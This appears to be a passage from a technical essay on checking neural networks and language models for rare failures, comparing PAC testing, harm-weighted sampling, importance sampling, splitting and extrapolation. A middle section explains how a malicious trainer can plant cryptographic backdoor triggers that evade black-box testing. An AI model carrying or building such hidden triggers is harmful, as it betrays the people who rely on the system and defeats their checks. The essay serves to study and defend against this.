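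Part of this argument may not apply to networks, because they are fast to test. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that very high reliability can be measured if a system receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight controls do not work this way, but a network that screens a few documents a day is such a system.

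In a later reply, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheaper computing allows much longer tests. They still consider their basic message valid but deny having set fixed numerical limits. As tests get longer, they argue, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test program judges each output correctly. That doubt is small when a tester compares a network with an automaton, because the program only has to check whether two outputs are equal. But running 3 billion tests instead of 3,000 does not reduce the doubt about whether the test words resemble those in use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic, arguing that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

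### Triggers planted on purpose

A lock could arise by accident, but a dishonest trainer could also build one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a network for approving loans. The company hides a trigger in the network, then sells customers advice on how to change the last few digits of their application to get it approved.

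In the simplest version, the trainer divides the input into n groups of numbers and chooses a secret bit for each. The trigger fires if the number of non-negative values in every group is odd or even as that group's bit requires. Any given input fires the trigger with probability 1/2^n, but someone who knows the secret can make any input fire it by changing at most n numbers. The network's output gives no sign when only some of the groups match. However, anyone who inspects the network's structure can find the trigger and learn how to use it.

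A stronger version uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can verify with a public key. The altered network treats one part of its input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the trigger determines the output. Otherwise, the network behaves as it did before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. Reading the weights may reveal that a trigger exists but does not help the tester find an input that activates it.

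The proof rests on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.
- The trainer is malicious. The theorem does not suggest that ordinary training produces such triggers.
- The tester can only query the network, and has time that grows at most polynomially with the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys.
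- The input is long enough to contain a signature.

The theorem is about classifiers with fixed-length inputs, but testing a recurrent network that reads the same bits one at a time would be the same task. If an automaton matches the original network, no PAC test, guided test or fidelity score that takes a feasible amount of time will distinguish the original network from the altered one, except with negligible probability. An attempt to prove that the automaton matches the altered network would fail, because the two differ on some inputs.

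Goldwasser and colleagues also plant triggers that a tester cannot detect, even with access to every weight and all the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. This construction works for particular networks with one hidden layer and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The researchers leave open whether such a trigger can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights.

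Cruder planted faults are much easier to find. Mayr and colleagues deliberately trained a network for a shopping website on sequences that broke the website's rules. The network had a perfect score on 16,000 test sequences, but a check for purchases from an empty cart found a violation in less than four seconds on average. The researchers could look for this fault because they knew which rule to check.

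### Weighting the test by harm

If rare dangerous words matter more than common harmless ones, the tester can draw them more often. Let U(w) be the probability of the word w in use and h(w) the harm that a disagreement on w would cause. The average of h over all words in use is H. The tester draws each word with probability

T(w) = U(w) h(w) / H.

If the hypothesis passes a PAC test on these words, the sum of T(w) over all disagreements is at most ε. Multiplying by H shows that the expected harm per word, which is the sum of U(w)h(w) over the same disagreements, is at most εH.

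Suppose one word in 10,000 is dangerous, with a harm of 10,000, and every other word has a harm of 1. The average harm H is then about 2, and if test words are sampled in proportion to their harm, about half of them are dangerous. With ε = 0.001, the expected harm from disagreements is at most 0.002 per word, so the automaton can be wrong about at most 0.2% of the dangerous words. An ordinary test with the same ε would allow it to be wrong about all of them.

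To weight tests by harm, the tester must know, at least approximately, how much harm a disagreement on each word would cause and how likely the word is to occur in use. In the valve example, every disagreement has the same effect, so weighting by harm leaves the distribution unchanged. Weighting would help only if the tester already suspected some sequences more than others.

### Checking only the forbidden words

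Mayr and colleagues check a safety property without first extracting an automaton for the whole network. They run the learner on the set of forbidden words that the network accepts. The learner's first hypothesis is normally that this set is empty. If that hypothesis passes the PAC test, violations have a probability of at most ε, the same guarantee as before. If the learner builds an automaton that accepts any word, the network certainly violates the property, because L* creates an accepting state only after finding a forbidden word that the network accepts.

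Checking a property is often much faster than extracting a full automaton. For the cruise-control network at ε = 0.0001, full extraction always ran out of time, while the property check passed in about half a second on average. Extraction also failed for the DNA network, but a check that the network follows a known rule about one region of the sequence passed in about 14 minutes, with ε and δ at 0.0001.

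The check can still miss violations. Mayr and colleagues tested a network trained on two kinds of brackets, running the check five times at each of three settings. At each setting, one run found a word that the network wrongly accepted, while others finished without finding any.

The tester can tighten the bound by drawing only forbidden words. If forbidden words make up a share r of the words in use, and the network accepts at most a share ε of the forbidden words, then at most a share rε of the words in use are violations. With r = 1/10,000 and ε = 0.001, that is one in ten million. The tester needs a precise definition of the property, the value of r, and a way to draw forbidden words in realistic proportions. This does not make the combination lock easier to find, because the network should never open the valve, so every word is forbidden.

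### Importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling makes rare disagreements more common in the test, then corrects the estimate for the change. Instead of drawing words from the original distribution T, the tester draws them from a distribution T′ that gives more probability to words suspected of causing disagreements. Each disagreement on a word w counts with weight T(w)/T′(w). The average over all drawn words is an unbiased estimate of the probability of disagreement under T, provided T′ can produce every word on which the network and the automaton disagree.

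Suppose a search has suggested the right symbol at every position of the 20-symbol lock, and the tester draws each suggested symbol with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. About 12% of words then open the lock. The tester weights each of these words by (0.5/0.9)^20, or 0.0000078, which gives the correct average of about one in a million. But if the search is right about only ten of the positions, the chance of opening the lock falls to about one in 29 billion. The tester will almost certainly find no word that opens the lock and estimate the probability as zero.

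Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling and other methods on small transformers. For eight artificial distributions of text, they estimated how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The two versions of importance sampling gave the best estimates. Both used the model's gradients to find inputs more likely to produce the token.

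Importance sampling requires the tester to know the input distribution exactly and to find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton point out that finding such inputs is at least as hard as searching for an attack on the model. Importance sampling therefore also fails when the event has a signature trigger.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language models that choose their outputs at random. The method draws answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweights them. This requires 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but the tester needs a reliable judge of harm and an altered model that produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original.

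Splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose the tester scores each word by how many symbols of the lock it gets right before its first mistake. About half of all random words have the first symbol right, about half of those have the second right, and so on. At each step, the tester keeps the words that pass, then copies and varies them for the next step. Multiplying the fractions that pass at each of the 20 steps gives an estimate of the rare event's probability. With 1,000 words per step, or 20,000 in total, the estimate would ideally have a typical error of about 14%. Plain random sampling would need around 50 million words for the same precision.

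Separating a rare event into steps requires a score that rises as the event gets closer, and the lock's accept-or-reject output does not provide one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, take their score from inside the model, using the margin between the target token and the highest-scoring other token. They also vary the model's internal activations instead of its text. This requires a statistical model of which activations are realistic, and when that model fits the extremes poorly, the method can greatly underestimate the risk. In their comparison on the same small transformers, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, which is as misleading for a safety decision as a passed test.

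### Extrapolating from ordinary behaviour

Extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare event without observing it. To estimate how often a model outputs a rare token, Wu and Hilton record its activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two parts and treat the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 recordings into over four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. In their experiments, this method was less accurate than importance sampling, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

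With this method, nobody has to find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if one treats the function as random. For a network, the tester needs access to the activations and a sound reason to assume that the two parts are independent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 paper, uses no samples, but it deals with simple networks with random, untrained weights.

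*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. For each query, the method measures the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even when it is tiny. It then fits a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extends the line to estimate the highest value in a much larger set of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested for the same task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

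The forecast requires test queries drawn from the same distribution as the queries the network receives in use, and a measure of risk that varies between queries before any failure occurs. If the lock leaves the network's output score unchanged until the last symbol, a sample of 5,299 random words will almost always show no variation due to the lock, leaving no trend to extrapolate.
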